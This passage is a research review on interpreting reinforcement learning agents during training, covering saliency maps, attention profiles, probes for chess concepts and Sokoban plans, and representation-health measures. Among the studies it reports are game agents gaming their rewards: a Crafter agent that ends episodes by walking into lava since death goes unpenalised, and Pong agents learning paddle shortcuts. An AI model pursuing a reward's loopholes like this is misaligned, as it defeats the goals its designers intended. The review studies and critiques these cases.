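Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps of agents. In 11 papers they found 46 claims based on the maps, 40 of which claimed to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three claims (7%) came with additional experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations based on saliency maps, using versions of two Atari games whose state they could edit.

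- **Aiming at tunnels.** A Breakout agent's map showed high saliency around a tunnel, as if the agent were aiming there. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency on the tunnel weakened in one direction and grew in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.
- **Reading the score.** Amidar is a maze game similar to MsPacman. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the saliency of the score hardly changed.
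- **Watching nearby enemies.** Enemies close to the player in Amidar looked more salient to a viewer. The measured saliency had no consistent relationship with distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on it.

The saliency map could still be accurate despite the Breakout result. The agent may have depended on a tunnel in one particular place without learning anything about tunnels in general, in which case the human description of the map was too broad. Atrey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use saliency to form hypotheses and then test them by changing the game.

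Another objection is that some saliency maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting from the output layer and working down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values, did not change however many layers they randomised. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the images, and the Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted plausible parts of the object. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures. Maps from plain gradients passed both tests.

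A method that fails this test is of little use for studying training. If it gives nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one, it will also give nearly the same map for every checkpoint in between.

LRP has a problem of this kind. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that LRP maps do not depend on the weights of the later layers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) describes the same insensitivity in the positive-only rule from the worked example. This rule is popular because its pictures are clear, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used it for their Breakout agents.

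Perturbation methods can have this problem too. Huber and colleagues ran the randomisation test on DQN agents, using 1,000 frames from each of four Atari games. They found that the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended less on the output layer's weights than a similar method that covers patches of the image.

One weakness of the randomisation test is that its result depends on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks with several objects in each image, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients passed the test. Failing the test on ordinary photographs is therefore a reason for caution about a method, but it does not prove that the method's maps never reflect learning.

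### Profiles of attention by object

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method to meet these objections. They compute maps for a fixed set of inputs, so any change between checkpoints must come from the weights. They add up the scores by object instead of interpreting pictures, compare groups of agents under controlled conditions, and test behaviour separately. They also repeat the main measurements with other saliency methods.

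The central measure is the *attention profile*. For an object o, it is

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) × Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

There are N inputs x, usually 50. Rₖ(x) is the relevance that unit k in the penultimate layer receives from the output. Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the part of that unit's relevance that reaches the pixels of object o, if the unit starts with a relevance of 1. To save time and reduce noise, the sum includes only the most relevant units, enough to cover 90% of the total.

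The invented network above, with h₁ and h₂ as its penultimate layer, can serve as an example for two input frames. In frame 1, b and p are both 1. The relevance of h₁ is 4 and that of h₂ is 2, so both units are needed to reach 90% of the total relevance. In frame 2 the paddle is dimmer, with p = 0.5, so the relevance of h₁ is 3.5 and that of h₂ is 0, and only h₁ is needed.

| | Ball | Paddle |
|---|---|---|
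| Frame 1 | 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0 = 3 | 4 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 = 3 |
| Frame 2 | 3.5 × 0.857 = 3 | 3.5 × 0.143 = 0.5 |
| Average, h | 3 | 1.75 |
| Share | 63% | 37% |

Beylier and colleagues report shares like those in the last row, although their formula leaves out the final division. An object's share can fall simply because another object has gained relevance. Frames with a high predicted value also count for more in the average, as frame 1 does here.

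Because the inputs are fixed, a map that depended only on edges would be identical at every checkpoint, which addresses the objection about edge detectors. But Beylier and colleagues use the positive-only rule for their games, so the problem that Sixt and colleagues found remains, and a profile could miss a change in how the last layers use the ball.

The other saliency methods do not fill this gap. Beylier and colleagues apply them to the activations of the penultimate layer rather than to the output, so the output weights do not affect the result. Agreement among all the methods therefore shows that the agent's representation responds to an object, but only the tests of behaviour can show that its choices depend on that object.

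### Bricks in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues' first case study compares DQN, PPO, A2C and QR-DQN on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and MsPacman, with ten agents per algorithm and game. A2C, like PPO, is a policy gradient method with a critic. QR-DQN is a version of DQN that predicts the distribution of possible returns instead of only their average.

In Breakout, the shares of the bricks and the displayed score fell early in training for all four, and those of the ball and paddle rose, before the agents' scores improved noticeably. Lapuschkin and colleagues had also seen the ball gain relevance before their agents could play. An engineer might use such a shift as an early sign that a run will succeed, but Beylier and colleagues did not test whether it predicts this.

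The bricks' share later climbed back to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% in A2C and PPO. This difference was not apparent from the scores, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400 points. DQN reached only about 200.

To find out whether the bricks mattered to the agents' play, Beylier and colleagues changed their colour and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (reward after the change − normal reward) / normal reward

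A value of −1 means the agent earns nothing. DQN and QR-DQN came close to −1 during training, while A2C and PPO stayed near 0. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the four. The studies of snapshots and logical rules did not include such a test.

The replay buffer explains part of the difference. Beylier and colleagues trained DQN and QR-DQN with buffers of between 100 and one million steps, using three agents per setting. With larger buffers, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers scored similarly but coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect on QR-DQN was weaker, so something else must contribute there. An engineer who saw the bricks' share climbing in a DQN run could try a smaller buffer.

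Final profiles differed between algorithms in all four games. Beylier and colleagues measured the separation with a statistic, R, which is 0 when profiles are no more alike within an algorithm than between algorithms, and 1 when the algorithms' profiles separate completely. R ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. The agents also differed in settings such as the learning rate, so this result compares typical configurations and does not isolate the effect of the learning rules.

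### A second ball in Pong

For the second case study, Beylier and colleagues built three versions of Pong and trained A2C agents on them. The baseline has one ball. The distractor version adds a second ball that never affects the reward. In the dual version, the agent gains a point whenever it hits the second ball and loses one whenever it misses.

In all three, attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to the agent's own paddle. The last shift coincided with better play.

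By the end of training, agents in the distractor version gave most of their attention to the original ball, and agents in the dual version gave most of theirs to the second. With 50 agents per version, the attention profiles separated almost completely (R = 0.97). Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents usually went for the ball that had more of their attention. The distractor agents still gave some attention to the worthless ball and sometimes played it, which Beylier and colleagues interpret as an unintended strategy.

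The distractor and dual versions differ in more than their rewards, although the paper describes rewards as the only difference. According to its table of game rules, the second ball bounces off the opponent's paddle in the distractor version but passes through it in the dual version. Some of the difference in attention may therefore come from how the ball moves.

The opponent in Beylier and colleagues' experiments also follows the height of the original ball, which made possible the paddle shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found. The opponent's paddle gained attention before the agent's own paddle did, so these agents may have learned the same shortcut, but Beylier and colleagues did not test them with the opponent hidden.

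### Body sense and vision

The third case study uses PPO to control a simulated arm with 26 muscles. The agent receives images and proprioception (body sense), which includes joint angles and forces. Beylier and colleagues treat each channel as an object and compare their shares.

In one task, the agent uses a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Its attention to body sense increased while it was learning to reach the joystick, then shifted mostly to vision when the rewards began to depend on parking the car. In the other task, the agent must press whichever of four buttons matches the colour on a display. It kept attending more to body sense than to vision. The buttons never moved, so the agent could learn where to reach without looking at them, much as a person relies on muscle memory.

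Beylier and colleagues suspected overfitting, so they trained new agents with buttons whose positions shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. After 50 million steps, these agents attended significantly more to the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009).

This is the weakest of the three cases. The agents with moving buttons had hardly learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average compared with 76.4 for the others, so their profiles may reflect incomplete learning. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive. The paper also gives conflicting numbers of agents for the training curves, three in the text and ten in a caption. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones and see whether it still reaches for the old positions.

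### Curiosity-driven agents

Pandey (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether curiosity changes what agents attend to. Pandey trained five agents for a million steps each on ten levels of CoinRun, a platform game. Some of the agents earned extra reward for reaching situations they could not yet predict. Pandey computed LRP and Grad-CAM maps at five checkpoints. Grad-CAM is a gradient method that marks broad regions of the image.

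The agent with the most structured attention used a curiosity method called ICM, and its saliency maps covered 37.6% of the image. Coverage was 35.2% and 33.0% for two agents with another form of curiosity, 31.5% for PPO, and 28.1% for DQN. Over training, the ICM agent's maps settled on platform edges and collectable items, while DQN's stayed noisy.

These differences are small, and Pandey reports no repeated runs or error bars, so they could be due to chance. The agents also differ in more than curiosity, since one uses a different network architecture. Pandey describes DQN's saliency as narrow in one place and broad in another. Without a test of behaviour to settle the matter, the study provides little evidence for its hypothesis about curiosity.

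### What object labels leave out

An attention profile can only include objects that somebody has labelled. Labelling is easy in a simulator that records where everything is, but much harder with ordinary video. The labels also restrict which frames the method can use. Beylier and colleagues require every object to be present and no two to overlap, which rules out frames where the ball touches a paddle.

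The saliency method affects how much of the map a profile covers. In the custom Pong games, LRP assigned most of its relevance to the labelled objects. The gradient and perturbation methods assigned more than 60% to the background, so a profile built from them covers less than 40% of the relevance in the map.

An object's share also depends on its size. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball, its share was already higher before the agent had learned anything. A 40% share for the ball and 20% for the paddle therefore doesn't mean that the ball is twice as important to the agent. Changes in one object's share over training are easier to interpret, because its size stays the same.

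The most serious gap is that saliency maps don't directly show relations between objects. To return the ball, a Pong agent needs to know how far its paddle is above or below the ball, but no pixels represent this distance. An agent that computes the distance could therefore have the same profile as one that reacts to the ball and the paddle separately. Speed poses a similar problem because it depends on how the ball's position changes between frames.

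## Probing for concepts and plans at successive checkpoints

If a Pong agent computes the distance between the ball and its paddle, that distance should be encoded somewhere in the network's activations, even though a saliency map cannot show it. Researchers have therefore searched the activations for such quantities at successive checkpoints to find out when they appear.

### Early timelines of activations

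One early approach was to plot the activations. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained agents to pick up an object with a simulated robot arm. Each agent's network has a shared base that turns every input into 64 numbers, and separate outputs compute the policy and the value from these numbers. The researchers recorded the numbers during three successful episodes. They then reduced each set of 64 to a point in three dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They repeated the plot for weights saved several thousand episodes apart.

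Some agents received camera images, and others received short codes from an autoencoder, a network already trained to compress such images. When the object always lay in the same place, the image agent's points became more orderly between episodes 5,000 and 10,000, about when its success rate began to rise. When the object's position varied, all the points had collapsed into one by episode 5,000, and the agent never learned the task. The agents that received codes had orderly points before training began, and they learned much faster.

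McInroe and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a well-organised representation to learn a good policy. The collapse supports a narrow version of this claim, since an agent whose activations are the same for every input cannot choose different actions for different inputs. The evidence is thin for milder disorder because they judged the plots by eye. A well-organised representation also doesn't guarantee a good policy, since the agents that had one picked up the object only about 40% of the time on the harder task.

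Later work on collapse uses numerical measures such as feature rank. But neither a plot nor a rank shows what the network represents. A researcher has to look for something specific to find that out.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe tests whether a chosen concept is easy to read from a layer. The concept, c, assigns a number to each input, such as the distance between ball and paddle. The researcher records the layer's activations z for many inputs and fits a weighted sum:

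g(z) = w·z + b

Only the weights w and the constant b change during fitting, while the network stays fixed. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe converts the sum into a probability. A common score, measured on inputs that played no part in the fitting, is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that always answers with the average, c̄, scores 0.

Take four invented Pong frames, and a layer with two units, h₁ = max(0, b − p) and h₂ = max(0, p − b), where b and p are now the heights of the ball and the paddle:

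| b | p | Distance | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe given b and p can do no better than predict 1 every time, so its r² is 0. Adding h₁ and h₂ gives the distance exactly, so a probe given those two values has an r² of 1. The layer has put the distance into a form that a weighted sum can use. It has added no information, because the heights b and p already determine the distance.

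A high score therefore means little without baselines. A probe on the raw input shows how much of the concept was readable before the network processed it. A probe on an untrained network is also needed, because random units combine the two heights in non-linear ways too, and with enough of them a probe may read the distance quite well from a network that has learned nothing. A third check replaces the concept with random numbers to make sure that the probe cannot fit arbitrary values. The probe also has to be simple, or it may compute the concept instead of finding it in the network.

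### Why a readable concept may not be a used one

Even a probe that beats all these baselines may be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are so closely correlated that a probe for the ball's height would reach an r² of about 0.99 on a network that encoded only the paddle's height. Testing the probe on new frames would not reveal the mistake unless the correlation did not hold in those frames.

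The network may also encode a concept that its later layers do not use. To find out whether behaviour depends on the concept, a researcher has to change the input or the activations.

It is often hard to change one concept in the input without changing another. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a queen that shields its king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so the edit changes two concepts at once. Changing the activations avoids this problem, but may push them to values that never occur in normal play, and the network's response may then be meaningless. A random change of the same size is a useful control.

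### What AlphaZero learned, when and where

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, published in 2022 by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, is the model for this kind of study. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a search through future moves with a network that estimates the best move and the likely result. The study examines only the network.

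The concepts came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine whose scoring formula includes terms such as king safety, and from 116 functions that the researchers wrote. They fitted a separate probe for each concept at every one of the network's 20 layers and at many checkpoints over a million training steps. The inputs were a fixed set of positions from human games, so, as with attention profiles, a rise in a probe's score had to come from changes in the network. Each resulting chart includes the raw input as layer zero and the untrained network as step zero, which serve as baselines.

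For many concepts, probe scores stayed low until about 32,000 steps, then rose quickly. At that stage, the scores increased through the network's layers and levelled off by about the tenth. From 64,000 steps, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75.

Some concepts became readable in the early layers and then faded in the later ones. Stockfish's measure of threats followed this pattern in well-trained networks, perhaps because the network uses threats to compute something else and then discards them, or encodes them in a more complicated way. Probing only the penultimate layer would miss such concepts.

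To relate the concepts to the network's judgement, McGrath and colleagues also worked in the other direction and predicted the network's value output from the concepts. The weight on each concept shows how strongly it predicts that output at a given checkpoint. Together with the changes in play, the weights give this order of events:

| Training steps | Change |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the worth of the pieces) and space begin to predict the value |
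| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to predict it too |
| About 32,000 | The weights on these three rise substantially |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopts standard opening moves |
| After 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces settle near those in chess books |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, examined games between successive versions before seeing the other results. He judged that the version from 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material, that the one from 32,000 steps had a solid grasp, and that the main advance by 64,000 steps was in king safety. His assessment, based only on the agent's play, agrees well with the order in the table.

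AlphaZero learned concepts on much the same timeline each time it was trained, but its choice of moves varied between runs. In one well-known opening position, two of the four trained agents strongly preferred one reply, and the other two strongly preferred another.

McGrath and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational. They did not alter the activations, so the study shows when the concepts became readable, not when the network began to rely on them. Probing also detects only concepts that researchers specify in advance. The team tried a method that needs no such list, similar in this respect to sparse autoencoders for language models, but most of the patterns it found in later layers remain unexplained.

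### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) supplied the missing interventions for an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agent, called a DRC, is *model-free*, meaning it has no built-in simulator for trying out moves in advance. It has three recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next, and each stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The network updates these layers three times before each move, and each update is called a "tick". Researchers already suspected that such agents plan, because the agents solve more puzzles when forced to stand still for a few steps at the start, which gives the network extra ticks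 of computation. But this improvement does not show what the network does during the extra ticks.

Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts on each square:

- **The agent's path.** In which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if ever?
- **The boxes' routes.** In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if ever?

The correct answers come from what the agent does in the rest of the episode. Since the answer for most squares is "never", they scored the probes by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each answer and weights all five answers equally.

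A probe given only the 32 numbers for one square in the third layer scored about 0.85 at predicting the agent's path. A baseline probe given the raw contents of the same square scored about 0.23. This baseline is weak because it has no information about whether an adjacent square holds a box. When both probes were also given the eight surrounding squares, the baseline improved a lot. The first probe improved only slightly but remained far ahead.

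The probes' answers, drawn as arrows on the grid, formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles, the network started with a route that could not work and then replaced it. While the agent stood still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate.

Bush and colleagues also built puzzles in which a tempting first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter. If the network searches backward from the far end, a longer corridor should take more thinking time, and it did. To solve at least half of the puzzles, the agent needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long and three when it was 14.

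### Steering the agent by editing its plan

For each answer k, the fitted probe has a vector of 32 weights, wₖ. To write a new plan into the network, Bush and colleagues added this vector to the activations g for the relevant square:

g′ = g + wₖ

They designed 200 levels in which the agent normally takes a short path to the boxes although a longer one exists. They added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short path and a direction vector to the first square of the long path. A trial counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long path. Another 200 levels offered a short and a long route for a box. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

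| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the control, random vectors sent the agent down the long path in about 30% of trials, though the rate varied widely between sets of vectors. Disruption alone may therefore explain some of the detours. The probe vectors steered the agent far more successfully, especially when they targeted its own path. Weak edits with the probe vectors had little effect, and very strong ones made steering less successful, probably by pushing the activations outside their normal range.

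In a further experiment, on 200 levels with a blocked-corridor trap, the agent failed every time unless it had extra thinking time. Adding the vectors for a better plan let it solve levels without that time. This result is harder to attribute to disruption, because random damage would be unlikely to improve the agent's play. But the effect depended on the layer. In the second, editing the box's route alone worked no better than the random control.

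### When the plans appeared

To find when the plans emerged during training, Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million transitions (single steps of play) for the first 50 million of a 250-million-transition run. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve with five steps of thinking time but not without it.

The probe scores for plans rose together with the agent's gain from thinking time. Checkpoints with poorly readable plans gained little from thinking time, and the gain became reliable only once the plans were well formed. The ability to improve a plan over successive ticks also appeared early in training and was associated with the gain in solved levels. At 50 million transitions, the probe scores were still slightly below their final level.

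The planning explanation could have failed this test. If the agent had benefited from thinking time long before it had readable plans, the plans could not have been the reason. Still, passing the test is weaker evidence than it may seem. The two measures would correlate just because both rise during training, as in the comparison with human gaze, and the fifty checkpoints are not independent because they come from one run.

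Another difficulty is that part of the rise in probe scores in Sokoban may come from the agent becoming more predictable. The AlphaZero study used fixed positions and fixed concepts, but in Sokoban the correct answers depend on the agent's own future moves. Early in training those moves are erratic, so even a perfect reading of the network might predict them badly. Because the answers change, new probes must be trained at each checkpoint, but this does not remove the effect.

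The evidence that the trained agent uses its plans comes from the interventions. Repeating them at each checkpoint would show when the plans began to control behaviour. Training several agents could also show whether the gain from thinking time arrives early in the runs where plans form early. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in other trained agents, including one with a different architecture and one that plays a small version of *Pac-Man*, but the timeline comes from a single agent.

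### Recovering the rules of the world from Q-values

The Sokoban plans describe what the agent will do. Two studies from 2026 examine whether agents also learn how their environment works, even though their training does not require them to predict the next state.

Q-learning takes the outcomes of actions from experience and solves the Bellman equation for the Q-values. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) reverses this with *P-learning*, which takes an agent's Q-values, policy and rewards as given and searches for the outcomes that make the equation hold.

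One goal may not be enough to determine where an agent's Q-values imply that an action will take it. Suppose the agent is on square 1 of a five-square corridor and the action is a step to the right. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| | Goal on square 3 | Goal on square 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the step leads to square 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Value if the step leads to square 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
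| The agent's Q-value | 0.9 | 0.729 |

Squares 2 and 4 are equally far from square 3, so the second goal is needed to identify square 2 as the answer. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world without chance, exact Q-values for a single goal are enough for almost any choice of rewards. If actions have random outcomes, their general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

Letcher and colleagues' largest experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, in which agents learned to bring the fingertip to four target positions. They trained networks of 42 sizes, ten times each, and applied P-learning at 20 checkpoints per run, for a total of 420 runs and 8,400 checkpoints. At the end of training, the rank correlation between a network size's return and the error of the recovered dynamics was −0.98, so better agents almost always yielded more accurate dynamics. The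 correlation was also strong during training. Each extraction took less than ten seconds.

The recovered dynamics were much more accurate than the Q-values they came from, with a normalised squared error of 0.00012 compared with 0.57. This may be because the Bellman equation compares Q-values with one another. If every value is too high by the same amount, most of the error cancels.

The second figure also overstates how well the method works, because P-learning began from a model in which the arm hardly moves, and that is already a fair guess over one short time step. A better test is whether the recovered model is good enough to plan with. Letcher and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside it, for goals the original agent had never pursued, such as reaching a given joint speed. In the real simulator, these policies performed almost as well as the best possible ones, a result that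 the starting model could not have produced.

In MountainCar, a car-on-a-hill task, Letcher and colleagues compared an agent trained to reach certain positions with one trained to reach certain speeds. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true model. The researchers take this as a sign that agents with different goals can encode similar models. But both models came from the same extraction procedure, which may have introduced the same errors into each.

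"Encode" is also a weaker claim here than in Sokoban. Accurate Q-values for enough goals mathematically determine the dynamics, whether or not any part of the network represents those dynamics. Better Q-values would also improve the return and the recovered model, which may explain much of the correlation between the two. Like an overly powerful probe, P-learning does a lot of computation itself. The experiments also do not show that the agent uses a model when it acts.

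### Editing the game instead of the network

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) tests for individual rules by editing an agent's input. The agent trained with PPO on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 with each change in health. Many achievements need a tool. For example, the agent must make an iron pickaxe before it can collect a diamond.

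The test used 3,483 game states in which the agent was about to collect a diamond, each in four versions, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. If the critic has learned that collecting a diamond requires the pickaxe, it should assign the highest value to the version with both. It did so in 95.6% of the states, compared with the 25% expected from random ranking. A similar test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, succeeded in 87.7% of states. The critic assigned a higher value to a ripe plant, which the agent can eat at once, than to an unripe one in 99.3% of cases.

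A critic that added one bonus for a diamond and another for a pickaxe would pass the diamond test without representing any connection between the two. Another of the study's results makes this unlikely. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the agent's possessions between early and late moments of the same episode, the late possessions lowered the value at both moments in 89.1% of episodes. The critic appears to associate a full inventory with few remaining rewards. A pickaxe alone should therefore tend to lower the value, and the diamond reverses this effect.

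Their test for water addresses the loophole directly by comparing differences. Seeing water should raise the value most when the agent is both thirsty and in poor health, and it did in 82.3% of states.

They also ran the tests on a fixed set of states at successive checkpoints. Results on the test for an achievement were noisy before the agent had ever completed it, and success rose as the agent began to do so. This fits the idea that the critic learns a rule from experience of the reward. Learning such a rule doesn't require much of a world model, since in the diamond test the reward is one action away. The whole timeline comes from one training run, and the edits test the critic's estimates, not the policy's choices.

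The inventory effect can also make the ordering test fail even if the critic has learned the rule. Stone is so common that having a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs to collect stone, lowers the critic's value estimate more than the chance of collecting stone raises it.

The critic's low estimates late in an episode drew attention to a fault in the agent's behaviour. In 69% of the test episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava, and the critic usually predicted a negative value just before. Death in lava carried no penalty, while staying alive risked further losses of health. Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying. This agent did not walk into lava, and it collected diamonds and ate plants more often. The result supports their explanation of the lava deaths, but it does not show that the inventory shortcut caused them, because the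 experiment changed the reward and did not test the shortcut.

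## Measuring the health of the representation: rank, inactive units and early warnings

Probes and edited inputs can only test for concepts that a researcher has thought of. Other measurements summarize the network's state in a few numbers and don't require the researcher to choose concepts first. They include how many independent directions the network's activations use, how many of its units have become inactive and how fast its Q-values are growing. Most take little enough compute to log throughout a run.

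Researchers developed many of these measures to study *plasticity loss*, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. An agent has to keep learning because its data and targets keep changing, but its outputs don't show whether it still can. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) gives the example of two networks that output zero for every input, one because its final-layer weights are zero and the other because all its hidden units are stuck at zero. The first network will learn new targets much more easily because its hidden units still work.

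### Counting independent directions

Suppose an engineer passes N screens through the network and records the penultimate-layer activations in a matrix Φ, with one row per screen and one column for each of the D units. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_D, measure how far the activations extend along a set of perpendicular directions. *Feature rank* is the number of directions that matter, but researchers disagree about which directions to count.

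Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the smallest k for which

(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_D) ≥ 0.99

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, square the singular values first:

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_D²) > 0.99

If the singular values are 10, 4, 2, 1 and 1, the two definitions give different ranks:

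| Directions kept | Share of the plain sum | Share of the squared sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 77.8% | 95.1% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The rank is 5 with plain values and 4 with squared ones, because squaring makes weak directions count for less.

Lyle and colleagues instead divide each singular value by √N and count those above a fixed threshold. If every activation shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the two previous ratios stay the same, but this count falls. They chose a fixed threshold to detect networks whose activations are all shrinking towards zero.

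Moalla and colleagues logged rank under several definitions and found that the values differ considerably but often rise and fall together. A trend within one run is therefore more informative than a comparison of ranks between papers.

The measured rank also depends on which screens are used. Moalla and colleagues use screens the agent reaches under its current policy, so the rank may fall simply because the agent has started to visit a narrower range of them. Measuring rank on a fixed set of inputs, as Beylier and colleagues do for attention profiles, rules this out.

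### Inactive units and growing values

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by comparing its average activation with the average for its layer:

sᵢ = mean |hᵢ| / (average of mean |hₖ| over all units k in the layer)

A unit is *dormant* if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose four units have mean activations of 0, 0.02, 1 and 2.98. The layer's average is 1, so each unit's score equals its mean activation, and a threshold of 0.025 gives two dormant units. An absolute threshold of 0.00001 on the activations gives only one. If all four activations shrank to a millionth of their size, the relative count would still be two, but the absolute count would rise to four.

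Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations!*, keep the form of this score but replace the activation with the gradient of the training loss L:

Gᵢ = mean |∂L/∂hᵢ| / (average of mean |∂L/∂hₖ| over the layer)

A low score means that the current data give the unit little reason to change, whatever its output.

The size of the Q-values is a warning sign of a different kind. In Pong, rewards never exceed 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 no true return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A network that predicts 1,000 must be wrong. Bootstrapping can make such errors grow. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, measure how fast the values grow:

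g = slope of the best-fitting line through log₁₀|Q| over an early stretch of training

Here |Q| is the average size of the Q-values in a training batch. If |Q| rises steadily from 20 to 1,000 over 10,000 steps, g is 0.17 per thousand steps.

| Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Feature rank | Activations for a batch of inputs, and a singular value decomposition |
| Dormant units | Activations for a batch of inputs |
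| Gradient activity | Gradients that training already computes |
| Growth of Q-values | Q-values that training already computes |
| Target-fitting capacity | Further training of a copy of the network |

The last measure tests plasticity directly. Lyle and colleagues load a checkpoint, train it for 50,000 steps to imitate a randomly initialised network, and record the remaining error. The test is too slow for routine logging, but they use it to check whether an agent has become worse at learning.

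### Why representations deteriorate

Kumar and colleagues trained agents on fixed sets of recorded play and found that feature rank fell after an initial learning period. In Atari agents with 512 units in the penultimate layer, only 20 to 100 directions remained in use. They attributed the fall to bootstrapping. Rank still fell when they restarted the network from random weights before each round of fitting or kept the policy fixed, but it stopped falling when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with observed returns.

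They also derived the effect in a simplified mathematical model. In each round, the network reproduces strong patterns in its targets more completely than weak ones. Its imperfect copy then supplies the next targets, so the imbalance grows. If a share s of a pattern survives each round, its size after k rounds is proportional to

1 + s + s² + … + sᵏ⁻¹

After one round, a pattern with s = 0.9 and one with s = 0.5 are equally large. Over many rounds, their sizes approach 10 and 2. Patterns that become small enough relative to the others no longer count towards the rank.

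Lyle and colleagues emphasize the long sequence of different targets that an agent has to fit. They trained networks on 30 unrelated targets in turn, using images of handwritten digits. Small networks fitted the later targets less well, but very large networks improved. In most Atari games, later checkpoints of the agents were modestly worse at fitting new targets.

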